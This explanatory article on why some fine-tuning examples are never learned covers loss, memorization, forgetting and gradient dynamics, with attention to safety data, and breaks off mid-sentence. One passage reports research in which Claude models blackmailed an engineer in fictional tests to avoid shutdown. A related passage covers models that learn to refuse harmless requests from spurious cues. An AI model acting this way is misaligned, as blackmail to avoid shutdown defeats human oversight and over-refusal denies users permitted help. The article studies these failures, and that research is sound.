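# Why Some Fine-Tuning Examples Are Never Learned, and What That Implies for Alignment Data

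## What does it mean for a model to learn a fine-tuning example?

Fine-tuning means taking a language model that can predict text and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a format and refuses to help with crimes. Fine-tuning generally works, but the model often still fails on some of its fine-tuning examples, even after developers train it until the error stops falling. How much this matters, particularly for safety, depends on what counts as having learned an example. Researchers use at least five different tests, and a model can pass one while failing another.

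### Loss, gradients and epochs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Claude Shannon had people play a similar game, guessing what came next in a text, to find out how predictable English is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) observes that doing well at Shannon's game is now essentially the training objective of large language models.

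The score in this game is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, one in a hundred costs 4.6. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one.) For a fine-tuning example with a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as

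$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the sum, so the model gets no credit for predicting what the user asks. The part to the right of each bar holds a detail that matters later: at each position the model sees the correct beginning of the response, whatever it would have written itself. Low loss therefore means that the model continues well from a correct start.

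Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and the training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every step would take too much computation, so each step uses one example or a small batch. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, points out that a single such step is noisy and may raise the total loss; the improvement comes from averaging over many steps. An example therefore contributes to an update only when it is in the current batch, and other examples determine the updates in between.

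An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and fine-tuning often takes several. Kopiczko and colleagues list two epochs for the open model Olmo 3, two to three for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and fifteen for LIMO, whose developers used a small curated set.

### The order of the stages

Pretraining is the first and longest phase, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Midtraining continues this on a smaller selection of documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning. Post-training is everything afterwards that shapes how the model behaves.

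Olmo 3 is a convenient case because the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and then a short stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training follows in three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts, using the loss given above. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO therefore doesn't need the separate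 reward model and reinforcement-learning loop used in earlier preference methods. In reinforcement learning, the last step, the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. The reward might come from a learned model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. *Controllable AI* (2026) stresses that this stage has no fixed targets. "Fitting an example" therefore has a clear meaning in SFT and preference training, but only a loose one in reinforcement learning.

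Each training stage uses less data than the one before. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) count 939,000 samples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for reinforcement learning in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Many experiments also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights.

The order of the training stages is not fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose developers ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, merged the five resulting models, and did SFT last. They had already included transcripts of agents at work in midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining likewise contains instruction data and reasoning traces. This overlap makes it harder to separate what a model learned in pretraining from what it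 learned in post-training, so anyone who claims that one outweighs the other has to specify where pretraining ends and post-training begins.

### Five tests on one refusal

Take a single safety example. The prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key, and the response to imitate is a polite refusal: "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with this request." After training, a researcher could call the example learned because:

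- its loss is low, so the model finds the words of the refusal probable;
- the model reproduces it, writing out that refusal when it gets the prompt;
- the model picks the refusal from a list of possible responses;
- the model ranks the refusal above an alternative, such as a set of burglary instructions;
- the model behaves as the example teaches on new prompts, which here means refusing other harmful requests.

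Low training loss is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a model can fit one set of examples more closely than another and still perform worse afterwards. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, took about 500,000 maths problems, collected correct solutions to the same problems from two teacher models, and fine-tuned four student models on each set. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and at around 0.6 on those from gpt-oss-120b, but all four students did better on average after training on the gpt-oss solutions. Llama3.1-8B, for example, averaged 50.5% on five benchmarks after training on the gpt-oss solutions and 29.5% after training on DeepSeek-R1's.

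Much of the difference in loss came from filler. About three quarters of the tokens in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions ended up with a loss below 0.1, and most of the remaining loss was on words like "Perhaps" and "Thus", where the argument changes direction. Refusals are similar. The first token or two almost entirely determine whether the model refuses or helps, and the rest is easy to predict once the model has written "I'm sorry, but". Because the average loss covers the whole response, those first tokens have little effect on it.

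Testing for reproduction has the opposite problem, because a strict test fails examples that any reader would pass. Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with only the marker that opens a user's turn, then searched its post-training data for the closest match to each output. They found almost no memorized data when they compared strings of characters, but at least ten times as much when they used a model that turns texts into vectors to compare meanings. One output repeated a training problem and its solution, changing little besides the four wrong answer options. It scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of characters, where the usual cut-off is 0.9. If learning required a close character match, a model that answers the burglary prompt with "I can't assist with this request" would not have learned its example. SFT has the same problem because it compares the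 model with one reference answer and, as *ProFit* (2026) points out, treats a valid paraphrase as an error. Adding more references does not easily fix this. With three per prompt, *ProFit* found only marginal gains on some reasoning tasks.

A multiple-choice test can check whether a model learned an example without requiring it to reproduce the original wording. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the original response alongside plausible wrong ones and run the fine-tuned model five times. They call an example unlearned if the model is right in fewer than a fifth of the runs, which here means it is never right. On average, about 15% of examples are unlearned. A model guessing blindly among four options would be right at least once in five independent tries about 76% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that the model learned the example,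 though failing probably does indicate that it didn't. The test also measures only recognition, so a model could choose a refusal from the options and still comply when a user makes the request.

Ranking the preferred response above the rejected one is an even weaker test of learning. A model can give a refusal a higher probability than one particular set of burglary instructions, give both a tiny probability, and then write a different set of instructions. The refusal can also rank higher just because it is shorter, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and a nine-word refusal has few tokens. Training on pairs doesn't guarantee that the better response becomes more likely, either. Ren discusses runs in which DPO lowered the model's confidence in both responses.

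### When the text is learned and the behaviour is not

Developers of safety data want training to change a model's behaviour on new prompts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced dilemmas very similar to the tests and always declined the unethical option. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered the rate to about 3%. Even so, training this close to the test did not improve results on held-out audits.

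One reason correct examples can teach so little is that they fit more than one rule. Anthropic's work on "model spec midtraining", which trains a model on documents about its intended principles before it sees any demonstrations, starts from the hypothesis that demonstrations underspecify the intended generalization. A set of refusals, for example, is consistent with both "refuse what would hurt people" and "refuse prompts that sound like these". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the second case. Apart from its openly harmful words, a harmful training prompt contains harmless phrasing, which a model can learn as its cue to refuse. The model then refuses innocent requests that share that phrasing. Such a model could pass all four of the other tests on the burglary example and still have learned the wrong rule from it.

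A model may also learn to recite a text without changing its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues name this as a key risk of training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. In their experiments it mostly did not happen, and models that recalled the text better also behaved better. Recall and behaviour can still diverge, but how much depends on the data, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

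### The loss floor

A model can also learn the behaviour while its loss stays high. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes refusal training on 9,000 prompts, each paired with a refusal drawn at random from a list of stock sentences such as "I can't do that." If the list had seven sentences, the best any model could do on a new harmful prompt would be to give each one a probability of 1/7. Its loss would then be $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ nats whichever sentence was drawn, all of it from uncertainty about phrasing, because the model would refuse with probability 1.

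In general, if responses follow a true distribution $q$ and the model predicts $p$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the entropy of the answers themselves. It is the loss floor, and no model gets below it on unseen text. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and training can in principle bring it to zero. For $k$ equally good options, the floor is $\ln k$, and *LP-SFT* (2026) cites a finding that the entropies of real models' next-token predictions cluster near $\ln k$ for small whole numbers $k$.

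Nobody knows the loss floor for natural text, and a model's average loss gives only an upper bound. The lowest average that *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports on recent text is 0.334 nats per byte, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The floor probably also varies by kind of text, since Scheibner and colleagues measured clearly higher losses on poems than on Wikipedia or general web pages. So a high loss on one example doesn't by itself show that the model has more to learn from it.

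A model can get below the floor on its training text by memorizing. In the refusal data, it would have to memorize which stock sentence went with each prompt, because the pairings are random and no other example helps predict them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, distinguish such information about a particular dataset from generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data. They estimate that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Choosing among seven sentences takes 2.8 bits, so memorizing 9,000 pairings would take about 25,000 bits, the capacity of about 7,000 parameters. This figure is rough, because the estimate comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but a modern model clearly has enough capacity to fit such data.

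Enough repetition makes a model fit its fine-tuning examples. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on worked reasoning, keeping the number of updates fixed, so runs with more epochs used fewer examples. After one epoch, the model's top guess matched 76% of the training tokens; after 32 epochs, it matched all of them. The training loss approached zero and the loss on held-out examples rose, a standard sign of overfitting, yet average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks increased from 17% to 39%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, so the model was not mainly learning the answers. Part of what it learned seems to have been how to finish a solution, since models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their attempts, compared with 89% for those trained for 32.

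Memorizing an example is therefore different from learning from it, though a model can do both. This leaves two questions. The first is why some examples stay unlearned after training has converged, when the model has room to store them. The second is whether their resistance shows that fine-tuning cannot override what a model absorbed about safety-relevant behaviour in pretraining. That second question is about behaviour on new prompts, while most of the evidence about stubborn examples comes from the other four tests. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail arose because Claude fell back on its pretraining, but they attribute this to gaps in the safety data, which was almost all ordinary chat without tool use. Reverting to pretraining in situations the data didn't cover is different from failing to fit an example that was in the data.

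## Which examples do networks learn late, forget, or memorize?

Much of the research on stubborn examples began with small image classifiers. A training example there is an image with a single label, so a researcher can check at any point whether the network gets it right. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, used such checks to record when networks forget. Let $\text{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies example $i$ correctly after $t$ updates, and 0 if it doesn't. A forgetting event happens when

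$$\text{acc}_i^{t} > \text{acc}_i^{t+1}$$

so the network had the example right, and one update later has it wrong. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Examples that the network never learns don't qualify, and Toneva and colleagues ranked them as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training examples were unforgettable in all five training runs. The share was 75.3% for the same digits with their pixels rearranged in a fixed way, and 31.3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Chance explains little of the forgetting. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the gradients to make the updates random but otherwise similar, the network forgot each example at most twice.

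They then deleted the least-forgotten examples and retrained from scratch. Deleting 30% of CIFAR-10 or 80% of MNIST this way barely reduced accuracy on new images, whereas deleting CIFAR-10 images at random reduced it quickly. The often-forgotten examples seem to carry most of the information, but deleting the most forgotten ones did less harm than deleting those just below them. Some of the most forgotten examples were probably mislabelled. When the researchers gave 20% of CIFAR-10 random new labels, the relabelled images were among the most forgotten and none was unforgettable. An often-forgotten example may therefore be either valuable or faulty.

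### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, brought this kind of measurement to language data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, as a classifier for $E$ epochs and recorded $p_e$, the probability it gave to an example's correct label after epoch $e$. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence $c$, and their standard deviation is its variability $v$:

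$$c = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_E}{E}, \qquad v = \sqrt{\frac{(p_1 - c)^2 + \dots + (p_E - c)^2}{E}}$$

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Ambiguous examples have high variability because the model's predictions for them keep changing during training. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability because the model gets them wrong throughout training.

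The ambiguous examples were the most useful. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, a model trained on only the most ambiguous third of the data scored 87.6% on a separately built test, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything. But when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17%, the model did no better than chance. When they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones, training succeeded. So what a model can learn from a difficult example may depend on the other examples in its training data.

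Many hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. The researchers flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande data, trained a simple detector to recognize the flipped examples by the model's low confidence in their labels, and ran it on the original data. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The remaining quarter to a third of the flagged examples had good labels that the model failed to learn, and confidence alone can't distinguish them from the mislabelled or ambiguous ones.

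*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to separate some of these cases. The researchers split a dataset in two, trained a network on the first half until it got every example right, and then continued training on the second half alone. The second-split forgetting time of a first-half example is the epoch in this second stage after which the network never gets it right again. Networks tend to learn mislabelled, rare and complex examples late, so learning time doesn't distinguish them well. But in the second stage, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all.

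For example, suppose the first half contains a horse labelled "airplane". The second half contains many correctly labelled horses, and every update on them pushes the network towards classifying the mislabelled one as a horse too. A correctly labelled example of a rare kind has almost no similar examples in the second half, so the updates there barely affect it and its prediction only drifts. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. They also tested a pretrained language model on film reviews, and all ten of the early-forgotten sentences they list have the wrong label, including "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", labelled negative.

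The same distinction could matter in safety data. A harmless programming question wrongly paired with a refusal resembles many questions with helpful answers, while an unusual kind of harmful request, correctly refused, resembles few other examples. A model might learn both late, but a developer would want to delete the first and keep the second.

Counts of forgetting events were poor at identifying mislabelled examples. Maini and colleagues scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing would score 0.5. On CIFAR-10, their own measure, second-split forgetting time, scored 0.94, while the count of forgetting events scored 0.58. On MNIST the count scored 0.38, worse than guessing. To explain the apparent conflict with Toneva and colleagues, they suggest that networks often learn mislabelled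 examples so late that they have little time left to forget them. Second-split forgetting time can also fail, because a large network trained with a very small learning rate in the second stage can learn the new half of the data without forgetting anything from the first.

### Fitting random labels

Maini and colleagues could train until the network got every example right, including the mislabelled ones, because large networks can fit almost any set of labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had shown this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which left nothing to learn except the labels themselves. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training images but 9.8% on new images, about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger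 network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues hadn't adjusted the training settings for random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

AlexNet, an older network, was an exception. It fitted 99.8% of the random CIFAR-10 labels without weight decay, a common setting that penalizes large weights, but failed to converge on them with it. The images and labels were no harder in the second case, so the training setting determined whether the network could fit them.

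The same networks do well on new images when they are trained on correct labels, so their ability to memorize evidently doesn't stop them from generalizing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why this conflicts with the classical account, in which a model generalizes because it is too simple to fit noise.

### Why rare examples need memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorization can be necessary for good generalization. He defined how far a training algorithm memorizes the label of example $i$ as

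$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i)$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on the whole dataset gets the example right. The second is the same probability when the example is left out of training. A typical horse scores near zero because the other horses are enough to predict its label. This definition of memorization is much stricter than common usage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Memorization in deep learning* that many papers use "memorization" to mean just fitting, and that one definition used for language models amounts to accuracy.

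Feldman's argument starts from the fact that real data contains many small subgroups, such as an unusual breed of dog seen from an unusual angle. He assumes that a model often can't predict a subgroup's label until it has trained on a member. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subgroups appear exactly once. Those that make up about $1/n$ of the population will probably appear again, so fitting the single example helps the model predict later ones. Others are so rare that fitting their single example is useless. The algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds from one example, so the best policy is to fit them all.

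He worked this out for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error. With ten classes, a model that fits these examples only by chance loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best achievable error is about 15%. A model needs to memorize mislabelled examples only if the rest of the data doesn't reveal the right label.

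For language models, the weak point of the argument is its assumption about unseen subgroups. A model can predict many rare fine-tuning examples from what it learned in pretraining, so the argument applies only to the rest.

Testing the theory directly would take millions of training runs, because the definition of memorization requires retraining without each example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models that had seen a given example with those that hadn't. About 32% of ImageNet examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of examples at random.

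That difference is modest, and the more convincing evidence comes from individual pairs of training and test images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 points. Retraining without the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the matching test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy. Most pairs looked alike to a human eye, but the strongest were near-duplicates, which reflect how people collected the dataset more than they reflect rare subgroups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorized rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

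### Learning and forgetting in language models

In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, a post on the site of the research group fast.ai, Howard and Whitaker (2023) reported that training loss fell abruptly between epochs when they fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions. The loss dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 after the second, and stayed roughly flat within the second and third. They first suspected a software bug, but other developers had seen the same pattern using different code, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They attributed this to the model memorizing each question after training on it once, so that the loss dropped as soon as the questions repeated. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually need many epochs to recognize a particular training image.

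To test the explanation, they raised and lowered the learning rate within each epoch and kept the questions in the same order. In the second epoch, the loss stayed high on questions the model had first seen at a low learning rate and fell sharply on those it had first seen at a high one. The loss rose towards the end of the epoch, when the model reached questions it had first seen after the rate had dropped again. These results come from average loss curves, not tests of individual questions, but they fit the explanation well. If it is right, a question's position in the training order helped determine whether the model remembered it.

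Fine-tuning also makes models forget earlier material. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the open OLMo models separately on 85 tasks and measured how much each task raised the loss on up to 140,000 pieces of pretraining text. This gives a large table, with a row for each task and a column for each text. In the simplest possible pattern, each text has a fixed fragility $\beta_j$ and each task a fixed strength $\alpha_i$, and the forgetting is their product:

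$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i \beta_j$$

This pattern explained more than half of the variation in the table, and a sum of three such products explained about 69%. So some texts are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. The rest of the variation depends on the task. For example, OLMo-7B forgot less of its text from the programming site Stack Overflow when it learned summarization, and more when it learned certain kinds of paraphrasing.

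Three products explained over 88% of the variation in forgetting in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in the newer OLMo2, which suggests that fragility is becoming less of a fixed trait. Fragility is also hard to predict from content. Jin and Ren tried four measures of similarity between the new task and the old text, based on words, internal representations and gradients, and none correlated with forgetting above 0.1.

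Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked at single tokens during pretraining. A language model's average loss falls smoothly, but they found that the loss on a particular token in a particular context usually stays flat, drops within a short interval and then levels off. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i))\big]$$

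Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The drop has size $\Delta_i$ and steepness $\lambda_i$, and the learning time $\tau_i$ is its midpoint. The variable $a$ can stand for training steps, the amount of data or model size. The same pattern appeared for all three in over a hundred runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In repeated runs from different random starts, each token's drop came at a similar time.

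For some tokens, the loss had not dropped by the end of training, and Wang and colleagues call these unlearned. A token may be unlearned because the run ended before the model could learn it, and more steps, more data or a larger model would lower its loss. It may also be unpredictable, with a loss that is already as low as it can get. The loss curve is flat in both cases. The tokens came from held-out text, so the curves show when a model becomes able to predict a token from the other text it trained on. A model that trained on the token itself could memorize it.

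### How much fine-tuning can store

At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, a whole model has ample room for its fine-tuning data. But fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which trains a set of added weights called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters can hold by training them on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits of information, and nothing in one helps to predict another. The results depended on the adapter's rank, which sets its size, and on whether it modified the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, or the MLP layers, which process each position separately.

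| Weights in training | Bits stored per trained parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPT-type models, from scratch | 3.5 to 3.8, depending on numerical precision | Morris and colleagues |
| Whole model of 2.2 million parameters, fine-tuned | 3.95 | Tan and colleagues |
| LoRA on attention and MLP layers, rank 16 | 3.40 | Tan and colleagues |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 3.06 | Tan and colleagues |
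| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 2.03 | Tan and colleagues |

The rank-5 and rank-8 adapters have nearly the same number of parameters, so placement alone made a difference of about half. Figures also vary across other set-ups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for its small transformers, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for factual knowledge.

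Even by the low estimates, a small adapter has enough capacity to memorize a safety dataset. Memorizing 10,000 responses of 200 tokens each, with an average loss of 0.6 nats per token, would take about 1.7 million bits. The smallest adapter that Tan and colleagues attached to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, stored about 2.3 million bits.

Training time is a tighter limit. After 16,000 training steps, a rank-1 adapter on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B had stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, but only 54% of the information in 3,200. By then the model had seen each of the 3,200 sequences about 320 times, and the amount stored was still rising. Training four times as long increased it by about 14%. Ordinary fine-tuning stops far earlier, after two or three epochs, but ordinary text is also much easier to fit than these sequences of random tokens.

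A small part of the experiment tested how much pretraining hinders the storage of new content. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit random sequence, because it assigned higher probability to sequences resembling natural text. An adapter has to undo that bias before it stores anything measurable. Yet on the 2.2-million-parameter model, most adapters stored about as much on a pretrained base as on a randomly initialized one, once training could adjust the scale of the random model's outputs.

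The training method mattered more. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in a task's training data and trained the same adapter with SFT and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The adapter stored 92% of the secret information with SFT but none with GRPO, because under GRPO the model rarely wrote a secret on its own and so received no reward for it.

### What "never learned" describes

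Toneva and colleagues concluded that forgetting statistics seem to reveal intrinsic properties of the data. The ranking of examples carries over between networks to some extent. The team used forgetting counts from one network to drop 30% of CIFAR-10 when training a larger one, with almost no loss in performance. Learning times are less stable. Maini and colleagues found that these times had a correlation of only 0.52 between runs with different random starts, and that networks trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer, learned examples of different difficulty together.

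Even a perfectly stable ranking only orders the examples, and whether a model learns the last ones depends partly on when the developer stops training. The hardest example in a dataset may go unlearned after three epochs with a small adapter but be fitted after thirty with a larger one. "Never learned" therefore describes an example under a given model, training method and amount of training. To show that fine-tuning cannot teach an example, a researcher would have to vary all three and find that the example still goes unlearned.

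## Why does a large loss not force a model to fit an example?

Training lowers the total loss, but the size of an update depends on the gradient, which barely grows once an example's loss is high. The examples with the highest loss therefore don't dominate the updates enough to force the model to fit them.

### A bounded push

A language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

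$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a target token $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which equals $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to one logit $z_k$ gives $p_k$ from the second term and, if $k$ is the target, $-1$ from the first. So

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the model's probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. A training step therefore pushes the right token's logit up with strength $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is that token's probability, and pushes every other logit down with strength equal to its token's probability. None of these pushes can exceed 1, however large the loss is.

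If the target has a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61 and the push on its logit is 0.99. At a probability of 0.0001, the loss doubles to 9.21, but the push is 0.9999, only 1% stronger. Even a target with a probability of 0.5, and a loss of 0.69, gets a push of 0.5. By contrast, the gradient of squared error, the usual loss for predicting quantities, grows in proportion to the error, so one outlier can pull the whole fit towards it.

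The distance the logits have to move does keep growing with the loss. Suppose there are two possible answers and the target has a probability of 0.0001, which puts its logit 9.2 below the other's. Suppose also that each update on this example closes the gap by at most 1, and that updates on other examples don't help. A model that sees the example once per epoch then needs at least ten epochs to bring the two answers level. After three epochs, the gap and the loss are both still at least 6.2. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same progress takes about ten times as long. An example can therefore stay unlearned because training ended too soon.

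The bound applies to the gradient on the logits. To get the gradient on the weights, backpropagation multiplies the logit gradient by how sensitive the logits are to each weight, and that sensitivity differs between examples. So gradients on the weights can vary in size more than gradients on the logits do.

### How other examples interfere

Updates on other examples may also change the model's prediction on a given example. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for this effect. If the model takes one step on example $u$, its log-probabilities on another example $o$ change by

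$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The last factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the error signal derived above. It equals the model's probabilities on $u$ minus the one-hot target, and it sets the direction and strength of the push.

The middle factor, $\mathcal{K}$, is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the model treats the two examples. It multiplies the gradients of one example's logits by the gradients of the other's, so it is large when the same weights move both sets of logits. Two prompts can look alike to a person and still have a small $\mathcal{K}$, or the reverse.

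The first factor, $\mathcal{A}$, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities and depends on the model's current probabilities on $o$. An answer's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change over all answers, so raising every logit equally leaves the log-probabilities unchanged.

The formula approximates the effect of a single small training step. To add up these effects over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, an assumption they checked for handwritten digits and for language models. With the digits, training on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other images of 4s, and slightly for images of 9s, which look similar. It hardly affects predictions for digits that look different.

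Researchers fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses, and every 25 updates they checked how likely the models were to give various responses to 500 of those prompts. The probability of the trained response rose throughout. Rephrasings of it first became more likely and later less likely, although the models never trained on them. Preferred responses to unrelated training prompts also kept becoming more likely as answers to the tested prompts, which may be why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with material from another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to safety training to study why models refuse harmless requests, looking only at the first token of the response to keep the analysis simple.

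The formula also shows how many similar examples it takes to outweigh one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a training set pairs one prompt with a refusal and 20 similar prompts with helpful answers. An update on any of the 20 affects the model's prediction for the first prompt 0.3 times as much as an update on that prompt itself. At the start, the model gives refusing and helping a probability of one half each. In one epoch, the refusal example then pushes the prediction for its own prompt towards refusal with a strength of 0.5, while the other 20 push it towards helping with a combined strength of $20 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 3$. The model becomes less likely to refuse the prompt, even though it is training on that refusal. Four similar prompts would be enough to cause this, because their combined strength would be 0.6.

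The balance changes later, once the model gives helping a probability of 0.99 on the 20 similar prompts. Each then has an error signal of only 0.01, and together they push with a strength of 0.06. The odd example's own push is now close to 1, so its prediction turns back towards refusal. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, saw this "zig-zag" path in small classifiers. On a synthetic task, the network's prediction for a hard example first approached the true probabilities and then moved to the label in the training set. They also found the pattern on CIFAR-10, where noise made it harder to see.

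Early stopping can end training between these two phases. On the synthetic task, most predictions were close to the true probabilities at the stopping point, but by convergence the network had nearly memorized its labels. Ren and colleagues consider early stopping useful because similar examples often point to a better answer than a bad label does. But the same process would leave a correct, unusual refusal unlearned.

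### One prompt with two answers

In the example above, the odd refusal won in the end because the model could fit the other 20 prompts as well. If the prompts are identical, it can't. Suppose a dataset contains 100 copies of one borderline request, 90 with answer A (help) and 10 with answer B (refuse). The model sees the same input each time, so it has to give B the same probability $p$ each time. The total loss is

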